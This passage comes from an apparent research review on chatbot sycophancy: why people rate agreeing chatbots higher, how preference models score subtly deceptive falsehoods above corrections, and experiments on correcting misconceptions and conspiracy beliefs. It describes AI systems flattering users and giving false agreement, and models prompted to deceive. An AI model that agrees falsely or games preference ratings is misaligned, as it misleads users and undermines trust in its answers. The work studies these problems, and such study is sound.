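The experiments used different scales, so a gain of half a point doesn't mean the same thing in each. Dividing the gain by the length of the scale (six points for a scale from 1 to 7, four for a scale from 1 to 5) adjusts for this, but it ignores how much people's ratings vary. Half a point is a larger difference when nearly everyone gives the same rating than when ratings are spread across the whole scale.

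The published intervals allow a rough estimate of that spread. For the ratings of quality in the live experiment, with about 400 people in each group, the steps are:

standard error = (0.66 − 0.27) / 3.92 ≈ 0.10

standard deviation ≈ 0.10 / √(2 / 400) ≈ 1.41

gap in standard deviations = 0.46 / 1.41 ≈ 0.33

chance that the agreeing chatbot gets the higher rating = Φ(0.33 / √2) ≈ 59%

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The same conversion gave about 64% for the average experiment on political bias. Here it compares random participants from the two groups.

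The estimates from the tone and label experiments apparently describe half the participants, so the calculation uses groups of 200. For the policy discussions, the result depends on how similar each person's three ratings were. The lower figure in the table assumes the ratings were unrelated, and the higher figure assumes they were identical.

| Experiment | Rating | Gain for the more agreeable chatbot | Share of the scale | Chance of the higher rating |
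|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, tone | Quality | 0.64 | 11% | 60% |
| Cheng and colleagues, label | Quality | 0.90 | 15% | 64% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live | Quality | 0.46 | 8% | 59% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live | Intention to return | 0.61 | 10% | 59% |
| Cheng and colleagues, live | Performance trust | 0.43 | 6% | 59% |
| Naveed and Fain, baseline against objective | Respect | 0.78 | 20% | 69–81% |
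| Naveed and Fain, baseline against objective | Satisfaction | 0.64 | 16% | 66–76% |
| Naveed and Fain, baseline against objective | Trust | 0.52 | 13% | 62–71% |

The accounts of the other two experiments, by Gadget and Lee, give only the direction of the effects, so they can't be placed on this scale.

For advice about personal conduct, the effects are similar to or somewhat smaller than the average in the older experiments on political bias. The effects were larger in the policy discussions, at least for respect and satisfaction. This difference doesn't show that people mind disagreement about plastics more than disapproval of how they treated a friend. Participants rated respect by how the chatbot had treated their viewpoint, which is close to rating whether it had disagreed. The objective persona's terse manner may also have added to the gap. Estimates from groups of 50 are imprecise,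 and the 95% interval for satisfaction runs from 0.39 to 0.90 points.

The 59% in the live experiment also matches the rate at which raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable of two answers, but this is partly a coincidence. The experiment's two chatbots took opposite sides, while pairs of answers in a preference dataset often differ only slightly in how much they agree with the user, which should make the experimental effect larger. However, each participant saw only one chatbot, so differences between generous and strict raters add noise to the comparison. People who saw approving and disapproving advice side by side might well choose the approving advice more than 59% of the time.

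Results on this scale also depend on which chatbot is used for comparison. The baseline would get a higher satisfaction rating than the objective persona in at least 66% of random pairings. The hard-sycophantic persona would be rated above the baseline in only about 45% to 47% of pairings, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even chance.

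## Experiments on factual claims

Facts couldn't settle most of the disputes and policy questions in those experiments, so preferring the chatbot that agreed was not clearly a mistake. It is a mistake when the user's claim is factually false, because the accurate answer corrects the user.

Some researchers have asked raters to choose between a correction and a false answer that agrees with the user, but the raters were not the users themselves. Others have had chatbots correct people who held a false belief, but they mostly studied whether the belief changed, and few asked people to rate the chatbot.

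### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues took about 75 of their 266 misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked those using web searches and GPT-4. To estimate how hard each misconception is to recognise, the researchers asked Claude 2 whether it was true and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". They then divided the list into eight levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

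In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

- Bare correction: a single sentence written by a person, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me."
- Explained correction: a paragraph in which a language model refutes the misconception.
- False agreement: a paragraph in which the same model argues for the misconception. Its instructions were to deceive people subtly and avoid obvious untruths. The researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

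The researchers selected the false answers to resemble the work of a very capable but sycophantic model. They do not describe selecting the explained corrections in a similar way, so the false answers were probably more polished than the corrections they were compared with.

For each misconception, five crowdworkers compared a response that corrected it and explained why with one that falsely agreed with it, making 1,330 choices in total. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more difficult. Sharma and colleagues concluded that ratings from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

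They also suggested that developers could improve preference models by combining the judgments of more people. This helps only when most people would choose correctly by themselves, and it makes the ratings worse when a falsehood fools most people. If each worker has a 70% chance of choosing the correction, and they choose independently, a majority of five will choose it about 84% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each worker's chance to 40%, the majority will choose the correction only about 32% of the time.

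The difficulty scale has weaknesses at both ends. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly the first six levels contain claims it rated almost certainly false, and the differences between those levels are tiny. Because the scale ranks claims by how likely the model rated them to be true, any claim on the list that is actually true would probably fall in the hardest level. That level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a careful reader could defend. Some workers who chose the agreeing answer on the hardest claims may have had good reason to do so.

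The researchers also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored false agreement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false agreement higher 45% of the time. The missing explanation therefore seems to account for most of the cases in which the unexplained correction lost.

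In another test, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 answers to each misconception, again under instructions to deceive, and had the preference model pick the best. Some answers refuted the misconception despite the instructions. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model still picked a false answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have picked a false one about 25% of the time.

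That comparison is a hard test, because truthful answers were probably rare in a pool written to deceive, and the best of several thousand falsehoods will be very convincing. Still, the preference model did somewhat better when the researchers opened the conversation with an explicit request for factual accuracy, so it could evidently detect some of the falsehoods that it otherwise scored highly.

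These results don't measure how attached people are to their beliefs. Many of the crowdworkers had probably never thought about whether Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States, another claim from the hardest level. They had to choose the better of two confidently worded paragraphs, and their mistakes show how easily a well-written false answer can persuade people with no stake in the question.

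If people who hold these beliefs rated the answers themselves, they might give corrections the lowest ratings on the claims that onlookers found easiest. The easiest level, where a correction should win most reliably, includes the claims that "vaccines are dangerous" and that "the Sandy Hook shooting was a hoax". Few onlookers would believe these claims, but the people who do are often firmly convinced. The hardest level consists largely of trivia and technical points on which most people would readily change their minds.

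### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran the best-known experiments on correcting people who already hold a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it at 50 or higher. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with the model, which was instructed to persuade them out of it, and the rest to discuss something neutral. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and took about eight minutes.

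In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief dropped by about 20% in both. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. The conversations also reduced belief in political theories, such as claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, for which belief fell by about 10.6 points more than in the comparison group.

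These figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had not screened participants as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still put the reduction at about 20%. The more detailed figures in the original paper may change slightly.

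Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Brendan Nyhan, whose work with Reifler made the backfire effect famous. He and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own.

Most people still believed their conspiracy theory after the 20% reduction, as Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. In the first experiment, belief ended below the midpoint of the scale for only 27.4% of those who discussed their theory. Sutton also argued that the psychological longings that draw people to such theories remain after the conversation. If so, people might accept the chatbot's evidence and still find the conversation unsatisfying.

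The researchers mainly measured beliefs and intentions, so their results don't show whether people would have given the chatbot a good rating. They did measure trust in AI before the conversation, and people who trusted it more changed their minds more. But the conversations also persuaded people with very little trust in AI, with estimated reductions of between 6.7 and 13.6 points for different groups of them. Evidence from a source people distrust can apparently still change their minds somewhat, much as readers in the capital punishment experiments learned from reports that they rated as poor.

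People were also harder to persuade when the theory mattered a great deal to them. These are also the people one would expect to resent a correction most. Among those who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the comparison group, less than half the average in either experiment. In another of the researchers' analyses, the median reduction for people who called their theory extremely important was 9.7 points, almost the same as the 9.8 points for people with minimal trust in AI.

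Later work has focused on why the conversations succeed and how widely they do so. *Just the facts*, a preprint on an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to a centuries-old form of prejudice.

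The effect also extends to very recent theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could counter these theories even though investigators knew little at the time. It was instructed to admit when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion.

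The evidence so far is against the idea that people accept corrections from a machine because they see it as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI also reduce conspiracy beliefs when people think it is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. These findings fit the experiment on personal disputes, in which participants rated identical advice higher when they thought a person had written it.

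Participants in these experiments agreed to a conversation and had a reason to finish it. Ordinary chatbot users who dislike being contradicted can close the window after one reply, click thumbs-down or switch to another product. The experiments show that corrections can work on people who stay in the conversation, but not how many users would stay.

### Warnings that the chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did ask people to rate a chatbot that had just corrected them. They recruited Americans online in December 2025 and January 2026 and gave them six pairs of statements about the economy. In each pair, one statement expressed what the researchers considered a misconception and the other the usual view among academic economists. The misconceptions were:

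- The government should cut its spending in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job that an immigrant takes is one job fewer for citizens.
- Trade deficits shrink factories and send jobs away.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American products makes the country wealthier.

Participants chose a statement from each pair and rated how strongly they agreed with it, from 0 to 4. In the initial sample, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 participants in the final sample then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

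Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One saw no message about bias. Another read that chatbots can have biases and that companies try to reduce them, but not which way the biases lean. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. One of these two groups received a stronger version, which also described the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photograph of him with Trump or Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat. All the details about Altman were true, but the researchers selected them to suggest opposite loyalties.

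Without a warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on average. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than without a warning (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned their misconception altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general message about bias made almost no difference, so people apparently became less willing to learn from the chatbot only when they thought it favoured their opponents.

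The 28% could be an underestimate. The researchers picked people who agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again anyway, for example because they had first answered carelessly. The experiment had no group that talked about something else, so their number is unknown. If 0.20 of the 1.20-point drop would have happened without any persuasion, the conversation accounted for 1.00 point, and the stronger warning removed 0.34 of that, or 34%.

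Warned participants also gave the chatbot lower ratings. The next table shows how much the stronger warning lowered each rating, in standard deviations. As with the experiments on personal disputes, the last column expresses this difference as the chance that a random participant without a warning gave a higher rating than a random participant with one.

| Rating after the conversation | Effect of the stronger warning | 95% interval | Chance that the unwarned participant rated it higher |
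|---|---|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot's arguments were | −0.31 | −0.42 to −0.21 | 59% |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge one's opinions again | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.10 | 56% |
| Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 | 53% |

The drop in rated persuasiveness is about as large as the gap in rated quality between the approving and disapproving chatbots in the live experiment on personal disputes (0.33 standard deviations). That experiment varied the chatbot's verdict. Here, the same model with the same instructions told every participant that they were wrong, and the researchers varied only what participants had read about the model beforehand. A developer who sees low ratings for corrections therefore can't assume that people disliked the content.

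The persuasiveness rating also partly reflects how much people changed their minds, since those who changed their minds less would truthfully describe the arguments as less persuasive. Their answers about using ChatGPT again better indicate whether they disliked the experience, and the warning affected those answers less.

Warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation. A language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning on behalf of a party. But a sensible person might also respond this way to an adviser after learning that the adviser has an agenda.

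Party loyalty can't fully explain the warning's effect. The warning weakened persuasion even when the misconception didn't match the participant's party, as with Republicans who supported rent control. The effect was also no greater among strong partisans or people who especially disliked the other side. These subgroups are smaller, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. But if people were mainly protecting their party's positions, the warning should have mattered less when the misconception wasn't one of those positions.

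These misconceptions are less clearly false than the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. The one about government spending is partly a view about what the government should do, and whether a trade deficit is bad depends on what a person cares about. Participants who resisted the chatbot disagreed with a professional consensus, but some may have had reasons an economist would take seriously.

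### Fact-checkers judged by people they contradict

People may also judge a system that corrects them by whether its verdict suits their politics. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, tested this in two studies with 1,372 participants. Each participant read a piece of misinformation about gun control and then a correction from an automated fact-checker. The researchers measured whether participants still believed the misinformation and how good they thought the system was.

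In the first study, people differed widely in how accurate they expected an AI fact-checker to be. After it corrected misinformation, their prior views on the topic helped to explain their opinions of it. People whose views fitted the misinformation presumably rated the fact-checker lower.

In the second study, Amaddio and colleagues told some participants that the system was right 67% of the time, close to what people expect of existing AI, and others that it was right 97% of the time. Participants who were told 67% still believed the misinformation more if it suited their prior beliefs, but prior beliefs mattered less among those who were told 97%.

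The researchers describe these reactions as biases, but a perfectly rational reader would show the same pattern of belief. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that a claim is true, another thinks there is a 20% chance, and a fact-checker calls it false. If the system is equally accurate on true and false claims, Bayes's theorem gives these results:

| | Before the correction | After a correction by the 67% system | After a correction by the 97% system |
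|---|---|---|---|
| Person who leans towards the claim | 80% | 66% | 11% |
| Person who doubts the claim | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| Gap between them | 60 points | 55 points | 10 points |

The gap hardly narrows with a weak fact-checker and almost closes with a strong one. People who still believed the misinformation after the 67% system corrected it may simply have taken its error rate into account.

The ratings are harder to explain in this way. Prior beliefs were more closely related to how reliable people thought the system was when the researchers had stated its accuracy, especially when they had said 67%. One might expect the reverse, because people who know a fact-checker's accuracy over many verdicts should learn little from one more, while people who have seen only one verdict can reasonably think less of the system if that verdict looks wrong to them. Participants may have doubted the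 stated figure, or may have rated the verdict in front of them instead of the system. Being told of a fairly high error rate may also have made people feel free to dismiss a verdict they disliked.

Every participant in these studies received a correction, so the results can't show how people would have rated a system that confirmed the misinformation. The studies also covered only one political topic, on which people have strong loyalties. A user who is corrected about why heavy water is denser than ordinary water is less likely to hold the correction against the chatbot.

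### A chatbot that leaves the question open

A chatbot can also avoid the conflict by presenting both sides. Shreya Dubey and colleagues tested such a chatbot on climate change in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered four headlines that reflected mainstream climate science and four that argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants chose headlines, read short summaries and rated the chatbot.

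People who believed in conspiracy theories trusted the chatbot Infobot more than people who didn't, and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. In the first experiment, researchers grouped 177 Americans by their belief in conspiracy theories in general, and the two groups had similar views on whether humans cause global warming. In the second, they grouped 58 people by their belief in conspiracy theories about climate change. The 23 people with strong beliefs again gave Infobot higher ratings than the 35 with weak ones.

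Dubey suspects that the believers saw Infobot as fair because it presented their views as equal to mainstream science. If so, the two groups reacted to the same articles with opposite prior beliefs. People who think climate change is a hoax rarely see a news source take that idea seriously, so Infobot agreed with them more than they were used to. The chatbot also presented hoax stories as ordinary news, which gave people who accept the science good reason to trust it less.

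Infobot never told anyone they were right, but leaving a false claim unchallenged can also count as agreement by the standard Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied to preference datasets. Dubey warned that this kind of balance could make misinformation seem legitimate. Her results suggest that a company could win the trust of people with false beliefs just by never contradicting them.

The evidence for this is weak. All participants used the same chatbot, so the experiments can't separate the effect of balance from a general difference in how the two groups see chatbots. People who distrust the mainstream media might prefer any alternative to it, including one that corrected them. The second experiment was also very small, and both experiments excluded people with moderate beliefs.

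In the first experiment, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but those with stronger conspiracy beliefs spent less time on the mainstream ones. They did so even though they approved of a chatbot that offered both sides. High trust in a balanced source is therefore weak evidence that people have considered the other side.

### The experiment that is still missing

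No published experiment seems to have varied both whether people's known factual beliefs were right and whether a chatbot agreed with them, then recorded how those people rated its answers. The crowdworkers in the misconception test were onlookers. The people with conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions held their beliefs sincerely, but no chatbot told them they were right. The closest evidence on how mistaken users rate answers comes from a small group of Americans in Community Alignment. When the answers differed, they chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time, whether their factual claims were true or false.

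Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods. They could pick a claim that divides the public, such as whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and recruit people from both sides. Each person would state their belief, then read and rate one of two answers. The answers would have the same tone and length, but one would explain that the habit causes arthritis and the other that it doesn't. Each answer would agree with half of the participants and contradict the other half, so differences in writing quality would not be mistaken for an effect of agreement. Testing several such claims would keep the results from depending on one topic.

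The same calculations used for the preference datasets would then separate the effect of agreement from that of accuracy. The most informative figure would be *W*, the increase in rating from agreement among people who are wrong. A positive *W* would mean that mistaken users prefer an answer that agrees with them to a good explanation of their error. Because those users would still think the agreeing answer was accurate, the experiment would measure how agreement affects ratings without establishing why.

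The sample would not need to be unusually large. With as many people as DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited, and half of them wrong, the calculation for *W* is:

standard error = 2 / √1,072 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection ≈ 2.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

That is about half the size of the effect on rated quality in the live experiment on personal disputes.

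The main obstacle is ethical, because the chatbot would have to tell people falsehoods they already believe, and the researchers would have to correct these afterwards. This seems acceptable for harmless subjects like knuckle-cracking, but it is much harder to justify for vaccines or cancer treatments, where it matters most whether people rate a chatbot higher for confirming a mistake. Researchers have gone further before, in work cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison where chatbots successfully promoted conspiracy beliefs. For dangerous claims, a safer design would compare a full correction with an equally accurate one that first acknowledges whatever is reasonable in the user's view, so nobody reads a falsehood.

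## Why agreement raises ratings

An experiment that randomly confirmed or corrected people's false beliefs would show how much agreement raises ratings, but not why. People may be defending beliefs they want to keep. They may have good reason to doubt a source that contradicts something they feel sure of. Or they may dislike how chatbots express disagreement. Developers need to know the reason because kinder wording would help only if the problem is tone, and proof of a chatbot's accuracy would help only if people doubt the source.

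### Defending a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two goals people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion. She argued that people with a directional goal search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade an impartial observer. They don't notice that their search was selective, so they feel objective. A rater reasoning this way would look harder for faults in an unwelcome answer and then sincerely report the ones they found.

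Some of Kunda's best evidence comes from her own experiment, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The two groups might have held different beliefs about caffeine from the start, so Kunda also tested men, who presumably held the same beliefs as women but weren't at risk. Caffeine consumption made no difference among men, and it mattered among women only when the article described the health risks as serious. Heavy consumers were therefore more skeptical than light consumers only when the article described a serious risk to their own health.

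The comparison with men is imperfect because a woman who drinks five cups of coffee a day and feels well has a little evidence against the article, while a man's good health is no evidence about the risk to women. But it comes closer to isolating the effect of what people want than most experiments do.

In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda had people read about a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a disease. Those with reason to dislike the conclusion rated the study's methods as less sound, but they still recognised which parts of the methods were stronger. If raters of chatbot answers behave similarly, they will rate unwelcome corrections somewhat lower but still rate good corrections above bad ones.

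If raters are defending their beliefs, agreement should affect ratings more when the belief matters more to them. Some of the evidence fits this. Taber and Lodge's students with the weakest feelings showed little or no bias, and the conversations about conspiracy theories changed fewer minds when the theory was central to someone's view of the world.

Other research that Kunda reviewed seems to contradict this prediction. When students expected a proposal such as higher tuition fees to affect them personally, they read the arguments more carefully. Compared with other students, they found strong arguments for the unwelcome proposal more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. Kunda replied that people can read carefully and still be biased. Most of these experiments presented only arguments against the students' views, so they couldn't show whether the students would have judged equally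 strong arguments for their own side more generously.

Expecting to justify their judgments to others can also strengthen people's accuracy goal. People with this expectation showed less bias of several kinds, but only if they had it before they saw the information. Asking raters to explain a choice they have already made may therefore come too late. Even asking beforehand may not be enough, since the students in Taber and Lodge's study expected to explain the controversy to other students and still favoured their own side.

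### Doubting the source

People who care a lot about a belief usually feel sure of it too, and confidence alone can lead them to rate a source lower when it disagrees. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows this in an economic model of the news. Readers in the model don't know how good a news source is, so they judge it by its reports, using Bayes's theorem. When the reports match what they already expect, they conclude that the source is probably better.

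For example, suppose a man is 90% sure that cracking his knuckles causes arthritis. He asks a chatbot that he considers equally likely to be good, meaning that it is right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning that it is right half the time. A good chatbot will agree with him if both of them are right or both are wrong:

chance that a good chatbot agrees = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

chance that a useless chatbot agrees = 0.50

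chance that it is good, if it agrees = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%

chance that it is good, if it disagrees = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%

These figures are the same as for the woman reading about the death penalty, and they don't depend on whether the belief is true. The man's mistake is being so sure of a false belief about arthritis. Given how sure he is, it is reasonable for him to think less of a chatbot that corrects him.

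The gap shrinks as people become less certain:

| How sure the person is | Chance that the source is good, if it agrees | If it disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64% | 18% | 46 points |
| 90% | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 25 points |
| 70% | 57% | 40% | 16 points |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Disagreement also changes the estimate more than agreement does. For the man who is 90% sure, agreement adds 12 points to his estimate of the chance that the chatbot is good, while disagreement subtracts 24. He expected the chatbot to agree, so he learns less when it does. This could help explain why the participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment rated the most critical persona well below the ordinary chatbot but rated the flattering ones no higher.

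Source inference doesn't require the double counting that Ditto criticised. After the chatbot disagrees, the man should also become less sure about arthritis, going from 90% to about 79%. If he double counted, by first lowering his opinion of the chatbot to 26% and then using that figure to weigh the same answer, he would end up at about 85%. He would rate the chatbot at 26% either way, so researchers can't detect double counting from the rating alone.

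A source's good reputation should make its ratings depend less on whether it agrees with the rater. If the man had started out 95% sure that the chatbot was good, he would be 97% sure after it agreed and 87% sure after it disagreed, a gap of only 10 points. Amaddio and colleagues' results on fact-checkers don't fit this well, since stating a system's accuracy strengthened the link between people's prior beliefs and their ratings of it.

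### Why experiments confuse the two

Two standard experimental designs for studying politically motivated reasoning change either a study's conclusion or which party endorses the information. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that these designs often can't show that people reason from political motives. Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis combined experiments of both kinds.

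Both designs assign people to versions at random, which makes the groups alike at the start. But a difference between the groups shows the effect of motivation only if the versions affect judgment through motivation alone, an assumption statisticians call excludability. It fails when the versions also affect judgment in other ways. For example, a finding that the death penalty doesn't deter murder is unwelcome to a supporter, but it also conflicts with what she believes to be true. Similarly, a Democrat who hears that Republicans support a welfare policy may like it less out of loyalty to his party, or because he reasonably infers that it contains things he would oppose.

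The same problem affects experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to agree or disagree. In the live experiment on personal disputes, a participant who had behaved well had both a motive to reject the chatbot's disapproval and good reason to think it was wrong.

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) makes a similar argument about research on global warming. It argues that most of the data fit two explanations equally well, so people who reject a message may be protecting their beliefs, or they may want the truth but have little faith in climate scientists. In one experiment it discusses, a message about the scientific consensus made most groups more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, but it had no effect on Republicans who knew a lot about politics. Either explanation could account for that result.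 The paper doesn't claim that motivated reasoning is rare.

They also draw the line between the two differently from Gentzkow and Shapiro. In their account, someone who wants to be accurate may distrust scientists in general, but shouldn't judge a report on climate change by whether it fits their belief about climate change. The man with the knuckle-cracking habit does judge the chatbot by whether it agrees with him, which is reasonable under Bayes's theorem. So even if a rating depends on the rater's belief about the question, that doesn't prove motivated reasoning.

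To separate the explanations, researchers need people whose hopes and expectations differ. A woman who finds a lump may expect it to be cancer and hope that it isn't. If a chatbot tells her the lump is probably harmless, the answer contradicts her belief but matches her hope. Motivated reasoning would lead her to rate that answer higher than one that confirmed her fear, while source inference would lead her to rate it lower. None of the chatbot experiments described so far tested people in this position.

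The next table shows how each explanation would affect the rating gap, which is how much higher people rate an agreeing answer than a disagreeing one. "Manner" is the explanation that people dislike how disagreement sounds, for example because it seems cold or disrespectful.

| Situation | Motivated reasoning | Source inference | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief matters more, but the person is no surer of it | Larger gap | No change | No change |
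| The person is surer, but the belief matters no more | Little change | Larger gap | No change |
| The person expects bad news but hopes to be wrong | Prefers disagreement | Prefers agreement | Prefers the kinder answer |
| Both answers have the same tone | Gap remains | Gap remains | No gap |
| The person can check the claim | Smaller gap if the facts leave little room for doubt | Ratings follow accuracy | No change |

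### How disagreement sounds

A blunt correction can annoy someone who would have accepted the same facts from a politer source. People can also respond with anger and fault-finding when they feel pushed towards a view, which psychologists call "reactance". Naveed and Fain's critical persona was terse, so they couldn't separate the effect of its disagreement from the effect of its style. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, a friendlier style had no significant overall effect on ratings.

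Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version opened with both sides of the issue and asked for the participant's opinion. Two agreeing versions then supported the participant's view, while two balanced versions kept giving arguments for and against. One version in each pair praised the participant warmly, and the other used a neutral, professional style.

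Participants showed less reactance to the agreeing chatbots (average score 2.09) than to the balanced ones (2.75), so even just continuing to mention the other side seems to have irritated people somewhat. Praise made no significant difference to reactance.

Praise and agreement worked against each other when participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Agreeing chatbot | Balanced chatbot |
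|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral style | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed more authentic in a neutral style than with praise. In written comments, 26 participants whose chatbot had agreed with them and praised them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral style thought it did so because his arguments were good. He took agreement as a sign of sound judgment, as a reader in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would.

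The evidence for this pattern is modest. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the two gaps, of 0.48 and 0.38 points, could each be due to chance. Only the reversal between the two styles is statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.033). Participants also barely noticed the difference in praise. On a seven-point scale of how complimentary the chatbots were, which also covered similar qualities, they rated the praising ones 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. A larger difference in tone might have had a larger effect.

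Sun and Wang also linked these reactions to trust, but less directly. They estimated that agreement reduced reactance, which raised ratings of how reliable and well informed the chatbot was, and that agreement raised or lowered trust depending on whether the chatbot seemed authentic. Only the chatbots were assigned at random, so the participants' reactions may not have caused their trust. People inclined to trust chatbots may simply find them less irritating and more authentic.

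Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, kept the instructions on tone the same and changed only how the chatbot treated the user's views. One chatbot affirmed them, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. After 391 people had discussed a personal situation with one of the two, they rated the support they had received. The affirming chatbot's advantage, in standard deviations, was:

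- 0.73 for esteem support, such as recognising the person's strengths
- 0.54 for emotional support, such as understanding and care
- 0.39 for giving certainty about what to do next
- 0.07 for informational support, such as practical advice and new perspectives, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero

The agreeing chatbot's advantage for esteem and emotional support shows that instructions about tone can't fully separate how a chatbot speaks from whether it agrees. People may feel understood by a chatbot because it agrees with them, even if its language is no warmer than a neutral chatbot's.

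The result for informational support seems to be only weak evidence against source inference. People who thought better of the source should also have thought better of its advice, but the difference may have been small because the neutral chatbot didn't contradict anyone. In the example of the man who is 90% sure, agreement raised the estimate of the source by only 12 points over no answer, and few people are that sure about a personal dilemma. With 391 participants, the experiment could also have missed an advantage of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

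In another of their experiments, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, including an affirming one and one that challenged their views, then chose which they would like to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. At least for personal problems, people seem to choose agreement partly because it is pleasant, though some seem to choose disagreement because they value objectivity.

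Tone may also affect whether a correction works. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a set of experiments on the Affordable Care Act, tested whether people resist unwelcome information because of their goals or for other reasons. The experiments were about persuasion, however, and people can learn from an answer without liking it.

### When agreement goes too far

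Praise made agreement look insincere in Sun and Wang's experiment, which suggests that more agreement doesn't always bring higher ratings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested this with five degrees of validation:

- Critical: questions or criticises the user's view.
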